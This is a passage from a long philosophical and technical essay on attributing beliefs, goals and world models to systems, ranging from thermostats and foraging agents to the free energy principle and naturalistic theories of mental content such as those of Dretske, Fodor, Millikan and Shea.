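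Their theorem says that an agent is a good regulator if and only if it is a subjective good regulator, with beliefs that come from the regulating set and goals that come from the good set. The proof matches the two definitions part by part:

- The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently. Staying in the set means that wherever the environment goes next, the agent's next belief includes that state.
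- The regulating set has a member exactly when some state of the agent has a belief that could be true.
- The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when the agent's beliefs imply that its goal is met.

The beliefs are thus the regulating set in another notation. This is why the theorem needs so few assumptions, but it also means that an observer who already knows the regulating set learns nothing about the agent by attributing the beliefs to it.

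The notation allows for false beliefs, because the agent need not be in the environment where it regulates successfully. Suppose somebody disconnects the heater and the room cools at every step. The sensor keeps reading low and the thermostat stays on. Under the interpretation based on the largest regulating set, the thermostat still believes that the temperature is between 18 and 20 when the room has reached 5 degrees. A reasoner with a better memory would have noticed the problem by the second low reading. She would have inferred from the first that the temperature was 19, and so expected a high reading after another step of heating. The observer is explaining the thermostat by the circumstances in which it normally works, as McGregor and Chrisley's scientist did when a magnetic field diverted the ball.

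### The doorstop and the detective

Artificial life researchers, who build and simulate simple lifelike agents, have produced many that perform a task with no apparent model of anything. Virgo and colleagues argue that these agents are not counterexamples to their theorem, because some models are trivial.

They give the example of a doorstop, which has one state, one action and one possible sensor reading, and works just by staying in place. The theorem still applies to it. Its belief is that the door is in one of the states in the regulating set. Those states lead only to one another, so the doorstop can hold this belief forever. The belief could be very complicated if the door's surroundings are, but it never varies with anything that happens to the doorstop.

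A detective is at the other extreme. As she searches for clues and talks to witnesses, she rules out suspects, and what she learns affects what she does next. Virgo and colleagues expect that the beliefs their theorem assigns her would reflect what she knows about the case. They describe her as highly "intertwined" with her environment, and think that many agents, including those from artificial life, lie between her and the doorstop. The thermostat seems to be near the doorstop, since it only switches between two beliefs.

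Virgo and colleagues allow trivial models because a doorstop holds doors open, and a theorem about every good regulator has to cover it. They could exclude it only by saying how intertwined with its environment an agent must be, and they don't yet have a measure of this. Conant and Ashby told designers to start by building a model, but that advice doesn't follow from Virgo and colleagues' theorem, since a designer can make a wedge to hold a door open without building a model first.

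### What the observer chooses

An observer who interprets a system in this way has to make three choices:

1. Which system to treat as the agent, and where to draw its boundary.
2. What to interpret the agent as trying to do.
3. How to interpret it as doing this, which includes choosing a regulating set.

The definitions treat the two machines alike, apart from the order of events within a step, so we could instead make the room the agent and the thermostat its environment. Using the largest regulating set, we would then say that the room believes the thermostat is on when the temperature is 18 and off when it is 21.

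The observer's choice of goal also affects the thermostat's beliefs. If she counts every temperature as acceptable, the largest regulating set contains every joint state, and the thermostat's beliefs rule out no temperature. If she accepts only 19 degrees, the thermostat is not a good regulator, because the temperature never stays at 19 for two steps in a row.

The system still limits what an observer can say about it. Suppose a faulty thermostat turns the heating on after a high reading and off after a low one. It can't keep the room between 18 and 21 degrees, whatever the starting conditions. But if the heating starts on and the room is at 19 degrees or more, the room gets steadily hotter, so an observer could interpret the thermostat as successfully keeping the room at 19 or above. Most people would call the thermostat broken because they know its purpose, which the two machines don't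 include.

Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could remove the observer by studying every possible choice together, scoring the choices against one another, or looking for biological reasons to prefer some goals, such as an organism's own survival. They have not yet carried out any of these proposals.

The proof applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the proof to systems that involve chance. Part of the difficulty may be that a regulating set has to keep the system safe forever. If somebody might open a window and cool the room by five degrees, however rarely, no temperature between 18 and 21 would be completely safe. A useful version would need to allow for regulators that usually, but not always, succeed.

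### World models recovered from behaviour

The thermostat has one task, but Richens and colleagues consider agents that can perform many. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to. They define a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

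Their theorem makes assumptions about both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change, and the agent can always see the current state.
- The agent receives a goal as an instruction. It chooses among at least two actions, without randomising, on the basis of that goal and what has happened so far.
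- A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a robot might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least 40% of the time.

They recover the probabilities by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot succeeds in gripping a cup 30% of the time, but we don't know this. We tell the robot to make ten attempts and to bet, by its first action, that it will have either more than *r* successes or at most *r*. It meets its goal if it wins the bet. If *r* is 2, the better bet is "more than 2", which wins 62% of the time. If *r* is 3, the better bet is "at most 3", which wins 65% of the time. An optimal robot therefore changes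 its bet when *r* reaches 3, so we can infer that its success rate is between about 26% and 35%. More attempts would narrow the range.

If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent performs perfectly on goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. To reduce this bound to 0.01, the agent would have to perform perfectly on goals with up to 5,001 sub-goals. An agent half as successful as the best possible one needs 101 sub-goals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent with 51 sub-goals is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

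The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that can achieve only single-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that no method could do better for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action, because such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. Success alone therefore doesn't imply a world model, and the argument works only for goals that take several steps.

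They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to manage longer goals. This suggests the method may work on imperfect agents, though the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it.

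*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that can't see the whole state, provided that *δ* is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. After placing its bet, the agent can do no better than move about at random until it has happened to make enough attempts, so it only has to work out which bet to place at the start.

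The goals also refer to the real states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

### Whether a recoverable model is a representation

A model we can recover from an agent's behaviour is not necessarily a representation inside the agent. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, the rule that maps goals and histories to actions. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

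An engineer could give the gripping robot a short list of opening moves, with one button for *r* up to 2 and another for 3 or more. We could recover the success rate from these moves as before. The list carries information about the robot's grip, but the robot could use it to bet correctly every time without having a state that stands for the success rate and guides its other decisions.

A defender of inner models can reply that a truly general agent would have no room for such a list, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. I think this is a good argument, but like the earlier one about lookup tables, it relies on limits to the agent's memory, which the theorem does not assume. The proof also uses only about *n* of the goals, which is few enough to list.

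The recovered model also can't be wrong in the way that a belief or an out-of-date map can. If an agent were badly mistaken about its environment, it would fail at many goals and the theorem would no longer apply. Richens and colleagues describe a variation that allows for error, in which the agent does well by the standards of its own model. Their method then recovers that model, accurate or not, but this version assumes from the start that the agent has one.

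An agent could also have an excellent inner model but plan poorly with it. It would then fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply, and the method might not find the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might still find the model by examining the agent's internal activity.

AI researchers have begun to cite the theorem as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which develops language models that simulate AI agents' environments, cites it as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. The theorem supports this if "world model" means what Richens and colleagues mean by it. But it gives no reason to train a separate simulator, because an agent that met the theorem's conditions would already have a world model in that sense, even if nobody had trained it to predict anything.

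## Goals fixed by self-maintenance and survival

An observer who interprets a thermostat as a regulator has to decide which temperatures are acceptable, but doesn't seem to need to make a similar decision for an organism. A bacterium that stops finding food disintegrates whether or not anyone observes it, so several theorists have proposed that an organism's continued existence supplies its goals.

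### Autopoiesis and viability

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system autopoietic if it produces the parts that produce it. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. A car factory isn't autopoietic because it doesn't produce its own parts.

W. Ross Ashby, who co-wrote the 1970 paper on regulators, had earlier described how an animal stays alive only while its temperature, blood sugar and other physiological variables stay within certain ranges. The edge of this safe region is the animal's viability boundary. Virgo and colleagues point out that an autopoietic system must maintain its whole organisation, not just some variables, and that this is hard to describe mathematically.

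Enactivists, who explain cognition by an organism's interactions with its surroundings, draw on both ideas. They hold that things have meaning for an organism because it must sustain itself as a metabolic system. Virgo and colleagues see a possible link with their own theorem, but in the theorem the observer still supplies the organism's goal. That goal may stand in for a hypothesis about how the organism evolved.

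### Information that helps a system to last

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call information semantic only if a system needs it to maintain its own existence. A rock's temperature carries information about the weather because the rock is warmer on sunny days, but the rock doesn't need this information to keep existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert test for this need by comparing what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its environment.

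Birds that have hidden food and remember where it is would be more likely to die within a year if we moved each one to a random forest. Rocks would crumble no faster if we swapped them between fields. Hurricanes are more like rocks in this respect, since a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean would be about as strong an hour later.

To measure the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the correlations by degrees. Let *X*₀ be the system's state at the start and *Y*₀ the environment's. A function *φ* groups the environment's states, and the system keeps its information about which group the environment is in but loses the distinctions within each group. The amount of semantic information is then:

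the smallest *I*(*X*₀; *φ*(*Y*₀)) for which viability under *φ* = actual viability

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing's state carries about another's. Viability measures how well the system still exists after a chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it by negative entropy, Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*), which is high when the system is likely to be in one of only a few states. They chose this measure because far more arrangements of matter are dead than alive. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million.

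However, low entropy is sometimes a poor measure of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could turn into something else while its entropy stayed low. A corpse in a freezer would also have low entropy.

### The food-seeking agent

The worked example is an agent in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle, at location 3, and the food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has an internal target that matches the food's location exactly. It moves towards its target, eats if it comes within one location of the food, and dies after five steps without eating.

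The target carries log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, about the food. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it makes no difference which of those the target is. We can therefore group these three locations together without costing any lives. If we grouped location 1 or 5 with them, some agents would go the wrong way and starve. The information that remains is:

(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

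About 60% of the agent's information is semantic, but this figure depends on how the agent uses its target. A differently built agent could survive with a single bit indicating whether to go left or right.

If we scramble all of the agent's information, its target is random. The agent then starves when the food is at one end and the target is not on that side. The first happens in two cases out of five and the second in three out of five, so the agent starves 24% of the time. The model gives a dead agent 100 bits of extra entropy, so deaths alone should reduce viability by about 24 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate a total loss of 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits of viability for every bit of information.

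They measure this after five steps. Their description suggests that nothing replaces the food an agent eats. If so, every agent will be dead a few steps later, and the same information will be worth nothing. The result therefore depends on when the observer chooses to measure.

The method also assigns each of the agent's states a content, which is the probabilities of the environment's states after the scrambling has removed everything irrelevant. When the target is 1, the content is that the food is at 1. When the target is 2, it is only that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability.

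Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that their theory allows for misrepresentation, which they connect with information that harms the system. In a second model, the agent moves away from its target, and its information lowers its viability by 13.7 bits, even though the target matches the food's location exactly. This agent acts badly on accurate information, whereas Sally, in the false-belief test, acts sensibly on a false belief. A theory of content has to distinguish these two failures, but a survival score doesn't show which one occurred.

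### Whether viability comes from the system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that measure meaning by an externally assigned goal, such as a trader's profit, because the information is then meaningful to the scientist who assigned the goal rather than to the system. They admit that a scientist also chooses their viability function, but reply that viability, unlike profit, applies to any physical system, and that an agent almost always has to survive to achieve anything else. They also hope that someone will find an objective way to derive the function.

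The scientist must also choose where the system ends, how long to wait and which starting conditions to consider. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the choices that give the most semantic information. This might automatically identify the agents in a physical world, but they leave that for future work.

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) describe viability as coming from the system itself. They simulated a forager that burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. It travels in a straight line until it detects food within a radius *R*, then turns towards the food and keeps going until it collects something. It can collect food within a smaller radius *r*, a quarter of *R* in their main simulations. They measured viability by the forager's expected lifetime.

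They scrambled its information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level *η*, the forager's aim is off by a random angle of up to 180*η* degrees on either side, and each detection gives it log₂(1/*η*) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Small amounts of noise hardly mattered, but beyond a certain level lifetimes fell sharply. The least information a forager needs to stay clear of that fall is:

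log₂[π / arcsin(*r*/*R*)]

A forager collects food only if it passes within a distance *r* of it. If the food is at the edge of the sensor's range, *R*, and the forager's aim is off by an angle *θ*, its closest approach to the food is *R* sin *θ*. When *r* is a quarter of *R*, the largest safe error is about 14.5 degrees, which puts the threshold at about 3.6 bits.

With little noise, the runs lasted about 750 steps on average, about 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel lasts. With a useless sensor and half a tank at the start, the expected lifetime at the main simulation's speed is 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts. The threshold stayed the same at six speeds and with three other search methods, including random walks.

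However, the threshold doesn't quite fit Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, which counts any information whose loss lowers viability at all. A slightly inaccurate forager still reaches its food but travels further, so even tiny errors shorten its life slightly. A perfect sensor carries infinitely many bits about direction, so the strict definition would make the semantic information infinite. Sowinski and colleagues get a useful number by ignoring small losses in viability.

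Their formula gives the accuracy a forager needs to avoid missing its target. It includes nothing about fuel or death, so it would be the same for a machine collecting tokens that did not benefit it. Survival explains why missing food is bad for the forager, but an observer who assumed that its goal was to collect food would have found the same threshold.

### The free energy principle

Karl Friston's free energy principle connects existence with belief more directly. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, summarise it as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". They begin by dividing the world into four kinds of states, which they illustrate with a bacterium.

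| States | In the bacterium | Not directly influenced by |
|---|---|---|
| External | Its surroundings | Internal states |
| Sensory | The cell's surface | Internal states |
| Active | Filaments under the surface | External states |
| Internal | The rest of the cell's interior | External states |

The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket. In statistics, this is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside.

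We can interpret the bacterium's internal states as beliefs by looking at which conditions inside and outside the cell accompany each state of the blanket. Suppose that when the bacterium's surface and filaments are in a certain state, there is sugar nearby 80% of the time, and the concentration of some chemical inside the cell averages 5 units. We can then interpret a concentration of 5 as encoding an 80% belief that there is sugar nearby. This interpretation doesn't require the bacterium to calculate anything.

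The free energy of the system's state is the sum of two terms:

free energy = −ln(probability of the system's state) + (gap between the encoded belief and the correct one)

The first term is small when the system is in one of its usual states. The second is zero when the encoded belief matches the true probabilities of the external states given the blanket. If the system tends to move in ways that reduce free energy, we can describe it as trying to stay in its usual states and keep its beliefs accurate. Its goals are then its usual states. This is an odd result for a person in chronic pain, who wants to leave her usual state.

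McGregor and Chrisley treat both autopoietic systems and systems with Markov blankets as special cases of their argument. Their first condition for a goal-like explanation is that a system tends to bring about some later outcome, and an autopoietic system tends to bring about its own later existence. In the free energy argument they discuss, the system is also ergodic, meaning that over a long period it spends a fixed share of its time in each kind of state. An observer can therefore predict both that the system will still exist and what inputs it will get. If the system is too opaque for her to predict its behaviour from its workings, she has reason to say that it acts as if it wanted to survive, or to minimise its free energy. But this gives survival no special status, because any other reliable outcome would justify a goal-like explanation in the same way.

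### Objections to the free energy principle

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers on the principle define the Markov blanket differently. Some define it by which states directly influence which others, and some by which states are statistically independent. Biehl and colleagues give examples of systems that meet only the first definition and of systems that meet only the second.

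Biehl and colleagues also showed that a central step, the free energy lemma, is false if read literally. The lemma claims that we can always find beliefs, encoded by the internal states alone, for which the system's motion reduces free energy. They describe a system that has a blanket in both senses but no such beliefs. If we let the beliefs depend on the blanket as well, the lemma becomes trivially true, because we can choose the correct belief every time.

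Replying to an early version of the critique, Friston and colleagues conceded that early statements of the principle had left out the assumption that the blanket arises because the states influence one another sparsely. They argued that the supposed counterexamples do not meet this condition, and that none of the criticisms undermines the principle.

Biehl and colleagues also pointed out that the gap between the encoded belief and the correct one can be arbitrarily large. Friston and colleagues call this unremarkable in itself and relate it to the difference between exact and approximate inference. That is reasonable for small gaps, but if the gap has no limit, we need some other reason to call the internal state a belief about its surroundings.

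In a simple version of the model, the bacterium's surroundings affect only its surface, the surface affects the filaments, and the filaments affect the interior. Friston and colleagues think this arrangement may be common, but Biehl and colleagues doubt that we should call the surface states sensory when they can't influence the interior directly.

Aguilera and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems and found that the principle's conditions held only in a narrow range of cases. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that a Markov blanket was originally a statistical tool for deciding which variables in a model can be ignored. Finding one in a model doesn't show that a physical boundary exists between an agent and the world.

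*One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers the charge that Markov blankets are rare. It replies to another group of critics, who had argued that some interesting systems have no blanket, and cites work suggesting that blankets become almost certain as systems grow larger, provided that we accept "soft" blankets that let a little influence through. If blankets are that common, the principle applies more widely but is less useful for telling agents from everything else.

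Biehl and colleagues say their criticism doesn't affect work that starts by assuming an agent minimises free energy. Engineers can build such agents by writing down a model of the states the agent should expect to be in, but in doing so they supply the agent's goal.

### A flame, a rock, a parent and a robot

A candle flame sustains itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it. An enactivist can deny that it is autopoietic, since it makes neither the wax nor the wick. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly distinguish agents from passive structures that form whenever conditions are right, such as the circulating cells in a liquid heated from below. If we swapped the flames of similar candles, the flames would burn as before, so a flame seems to have no semantic information.

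But suppose the candle could be in any of eight places on a table. The flame is always on the wick, so its position carries three bits of information about the candle's position. If we scrambled this information, the flame would be over bare table seven times out of eight and would go out. All three bits therefore count as semantic. We could avoid this result by treating the candle as part of the system, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary that gives the most semantic information, which would separate the flame from the candle.

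The rock will probably outlast every bird in the forest, but it doesn't need any information to do so. It tends to bring about its own later existence, which meets McGregor and Chrisley's first condition, but it fails their second because we can predict what it will do in the meantime without assuming that it will survive.

Suppose a parent sees a child fall through the ice, jumps in and saves the child, but drowns. Without the information that the child was in danger, the parent would have lived, so the information has negative value for the parent's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe systems for which information has negative value as behaving "pathologically", and give the example of a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away. Yet the parent's action makes sense given the goal of saving the child.

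We could instead treat the family as the system, but then the goal would belong to the family rather than to the parent. This also wouldn't explain why people die for strangers. An evolutionary explanation could be that parents who protected their children left more descendants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert can't use this explanation, because they want a theory that doesn't depend on a system's history.

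A warehouse robot fetches boxes, and its owners charge and repair it. If we scrambled its information about the boxes, it would bring the wrong ones but be in equally good condition an hour later, so none of that information is semantic. An enactivist may accept this and say the only real goals here are the owners'. But we can still predict the robot's route from the goal of fetching a certain box. And if the owners scrap robots that keep bringing the wrong boxes, the same information becomes semantic when we measure survival over a year.

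An artificial pancreas, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention, makes the problem sharper. It measures its wearer's blood sugar and delivers insulin. Its readings help keep the wearer alive, but the device would last just as long if they were wrong. Suppose its sensor drifts and it delivers too much insulin. The obvious description is that the device registered the wearer's blood sugar as higher than it was. That is an error in the device's own state, but the device's survival can't be what makes it an error.

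## What makes an inner state represent something

The artificial pancreas with the drifting sensor is in error only if its state is about its wearer's blood sugar, and not just about whatever is happening at the sensor. The content question is what could make the state about one rather than the other. Successful belief-goal predictions of the device do not answer that question.

Most philosophers who work on what makes an inner state represent something want to explain it without mentioning meaning or minds. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, looks at simple states, such as those that guide a reaching arm or keep track of a rat's location, and leaves out conscious states and ordinary beliefs and desires. The simpler states are closer to what we might find in a robot or a blob.

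### Correlation

Smoke coming from a window makes it more likely that the house is on fire. On Shea's definition, one thing's being in state *F* carries information about another's being in state *G* if it changes the probability of *G*:

P(*G* | *F*) ≠ P(*G*)

An animal that can't detect something that matters to it can respond instead to something detectable that correlates with it. But the correlation must hold in new cases for the same reason it held in the old ones. Suppose somebody falls ill after eating meat of a certain shade of green, and then avoids leaves of that shade too. If the shade also indicates a toxin in the leaves, she is right to avoid them, but only by luck, because bacteria explain the link between colour and illness in the meat, while the plant's defences explain it in the leaves.

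Correlation alone can't determine what an inner state represents, because every state correlates with too many things. Brain activity that correlates with a nearby predator also correlates with a pattern of light on the retina, usually more strongly. We also can't assume that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. As Shea points out, my belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that I have been thinking about food than that there is any milk. And an animal may sensibly rely on a very weak sign of a predator, since ignoring it could be fatal.

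If representation were only correlation, an inner state could also never misrepresent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts two senses of "mean". Colleen's spots can mean that she has measles only if she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she is ill, and a theory of content has to explain how an inner state could likewise keep its meaning when it is false.

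### The disjunction problem

Suppose certain cells in a woman's brain fire when she sees a dog, and also when she sees a fox in poor light. We want to say that the firing means "dog" and that she mistook the fox for a dog. But the firing is a more reliable sign of "dog or fox" than of "dog", and if it means "dog or fox", she made no mistake. We can add every other cause of the firing to its meaning, until the firing could never be inaccurate. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

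One response is that the firing represents only what causes it in good conditions, which rules out foxes in fog. This doesn't rule out the pattern of light on the retina, which causes the firing in any conditions. Fodor also asked why good conditions should fix what the firing means in bad ones. In poor light the cells respond to dogs and foxes alike, so perhaps their firing then means "dog or fox".

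Fred Dretske's first theory, from 1981, relied on a learning period in which a teacher makes sure that only dogs set off the cells. If anything else sets them off later, that response is a mistake. Fodor replied that a fox would also have set them off if one had appeared on the last day of training, so the pupil might just as well have learned "dog or fox". Saying that the teacher had dogs in mind doesn't help, because the teacher's thoughts then provide the content that the theory was supposed to explain.

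### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from the idea that foxes set off the cells only because dogs do, while dogs would set them off even if foxes didn't. On this theory, a state means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at the time, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

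The third condition deals with the case of Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so first, but salivation isn't a thought about food. The theory also explains how the question "What kind of animal is Fido?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is present.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems with the theory. A surgeon with an electrode could make the cells fire even if dogs had no effect on them, so the electrode's power to do so doesn't depend on the dogs', and the second condition fails. The earlier problem with the retina also returns. Suppose, for simplicity, that dogs affect the cells through a single visual pattern. If the pattern stopped setting off the cells, dogs would stop too, but if dogs changed their appearance, the pattern would still set off the cells. The theory then implies that the cells represent the pattern.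 In reality, many different sights and sounds of dogs set off the cells, and each would still do so without the others, so there may be no basic law for the rest to depend on.

It is also unclear why such a dependence should exist. The cells' firing is a chemical event, which many things could presumably cause independently of dogs. The obvious explanation, that she mistakes foxes for dogs, assumes that the firing already means "dog".

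### Functions from selection and learning

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature. We could use the column to measure either, and whether a reading is wrong depends on which one it is supposed to measure. The people who make and use thermometers decide that, but to explain what brain states represent, we need functions that nobody assigned.

David Papineau defines purposes by selection in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. A thing's purpose is to do B if it is there now because some past process selected things that do B. The process can be natural selection or individual learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar because pressing it brings food.

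Functions of this kind provide a standard of error that doesn't depend on how often they are fulfilled. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though few do. This removes a difficulty with McGregor and Chrisley's blob, whose supposed belief reversed when the magnetic field was on in most of the trials. If blobs had evolved to follow balls, that would remain their function however many trials had the field on.

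In Dretske's later theory, from 1988, a state gets its content through learning. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on an animal's right, and the light puts the animal's brain into a certain state. The animal reaches right, gets the peanut and, after enough rewards, reaches right whenever it is in that state. The state now controls the reaching because it indicated a peanut on the right, and Dretske takes its content to be that a peanut is there. If somebody later switches on the light with no peanut there, the state misrepresents.

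Ruth Millikan emphasizes the mechanism that uses the state, which philosophers call its consumer. When a honeybee returns from a patch of flowers, it dances, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. If a dance sends them 400 metres towards the sun, then on Millikan's theory it means that there is nectar 400 metres away in that direction, because such flights fed the bees' ancestors when nectar was there. The meaning doesn't depend on what the dancer's eyes or nerves were doing. A dance at an angle that no bee has used before also has content, because the bees respond to angles by a general rule.

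Papineau applies a similar idea to beliefs and desires. A desire is for whatever result it was selected to bring about, and a belief is true in the conditions in which the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires. A soldier's belief that he won't be hurt looks like a counterexample, because evolution may have encouraged such beliefs even when they are false, to stop people flinching in battle. Papineau answers that preventing flinching is a special purpose, which bypasses the usual purpose of beliefs. He imagines a coward who cares more about staying unhurt than about winning. If the coward is persuaded that he is safe and joins the fight, he gets what he wants only if the belief is true. The answer seems sound for people, but it requires that we can separate a creature's beliefs from its desires, which we can't do for the blob.

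### The frog and the pellet

Cells in a frog's retina respond to small, dark, moving things, and their firing makes the frog shoot out its tongue. In a pond, most such things are flies. If an experimenter flicks an inedible pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it, whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the firing represents.

| Content of the firing | Frog snaps at an inedible pellet | Frog snaps at an edible beetle |
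|---|---|---|
| Fly | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Frog food | Mistaken | Accurate |
| Small dark moving thing | Accurate | Accurate |

The firing correlates with all three. Asymmetric dependence seems to favour the third, since flies would stop setting off the cells if they became large and pale, while small dark things would still set them off. But the same reasoning then favours the pattern on the retina over the small dark thing.

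Dretske allows that natural selection can give a state the function of indicating something, so the frog's state can count as a representation. But according to Shea, Dretske denies that what such a state indicates explains the behaviour, because the frog didn't learn to snap.

Millikan looks for the condition that explains how snapping helped frogs survive, which seems to be the presence of food. Fodor objected that selection can't favor snapping at food over snapping at things that look like it. Frogs that snapped at small dark things in the same ponds would have been the same frogs, so they would have done equally well. The usual reply, that only the food did them any good, is true, but the frogs got the food because it was small and dark, so both properties belong in a full account of how they survived.

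Karen Neander argues that the frog's state represents a small dark moving thing, because nothing inside the frog has malfunctioned when it snaps at a pellet. She also appeals to research on toads that describes certain visual cells as sensitive to worm-like stimuli rather than to prey. *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) objects that this research supports her only if we already accept part of her theory, that a state can represent only what it is causally sensitive to. Scientists also don't use such descriptions consistently. Of three papers on one type of cell in a moth's ear, one mentions bats' calls, another the risk of being eaten, and the third ultrasound.

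Shea thinks the contents Neander assigns are poor at explaining failure. If a toad moves somewhere full of small dark things that aren't food, it will do badly, although on Neander's view it represents everything correctly. Neander could answer that the toad does badly because those things aren't food, which explains the failure without appealing to misrepresentation. So they disagree partly about what we want contents to explain. Shea wants them to explain how well an animal copes with its surroundings, while Neander is closer to biologists who want to know how it detects its prey.

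### Inner maps

Some representations seem to work as a group. On a map, the distance between two dots stands for the distance between two towns. Shea defines a structural correspondence as a rule *f* that pairs vehicles with things in the world, so that a relation *V* holds between two vehicles exactly when a relation *H* holds between the things paired with them:

*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) ↔ *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

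Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places become linked, so that activity in one tends to set off the other. The links then correspond to nearness between places. Without moving, the rat can activate a series of these cells to compare routes to food, and then take the shortest.

Correspondences like this are easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, in London, already corresponded to the towns and rivers of India under some pairing, long before the Survey of India produced a map. As with Putnam's rock, someone who already knows the answer can always choose labels that fit. Correspondence alone also doesn't allow for error, because a map with a town in the wrong place corresponds perfectly to some other arrangement of towns.

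Shea therefore adds two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the relation in the world must matter to what the system does. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail the first requirement. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we could order the calls to match. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never use the ordering, so the ordering represents nothing. The rat does use the links between its place cells. If two cells became linked by accident although their places were far apart, the rat would represent a short cut that didn't exist.

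### When a correlation becomes a content

Shea's own theory combines these ingredients. It starts with what he calls a task function, an outcome that meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome from a range of starting points and despite some disturbances, much as Nagel required of goal-directed systems. Second, having produced it in the past must help to explain why the system still does so, through natural selection, learning from feedback, or the system's own survival. A marble that keeps returning to the bottom of a bowl may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because its past returns don't help to explain, in any of these ways, why it still returns.

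Shea illustrates the theory with a toy vehicle that runs along a line and needs to recharge. It has four working parts:

- *r* varies with the vehicle's position.
- *t* changes at random until the vehicle happens to find the charger, after which it stays at the value that took the vehicle there.
- *δ* is the difference *t* − *r*.
- *a* sets the speed of the wheels according to *δ*.

Suppose the charger is at 50 cm. When the vehicle is at 20 cm, *r* is 20 and *δ* is 30, so the vehicle moves forward. At 50 cm, *δ* is zero and the vehicle stops. If somebody pushes it past the charger, *δ* becomes negative and it moves back. Now suppose a fault adds 10 to *r*. The vehicle stops at 40 cm, where *r* is 50, and its battery runs down. We can explain this failure by saying that *r* misrepresented the vehicle's position.

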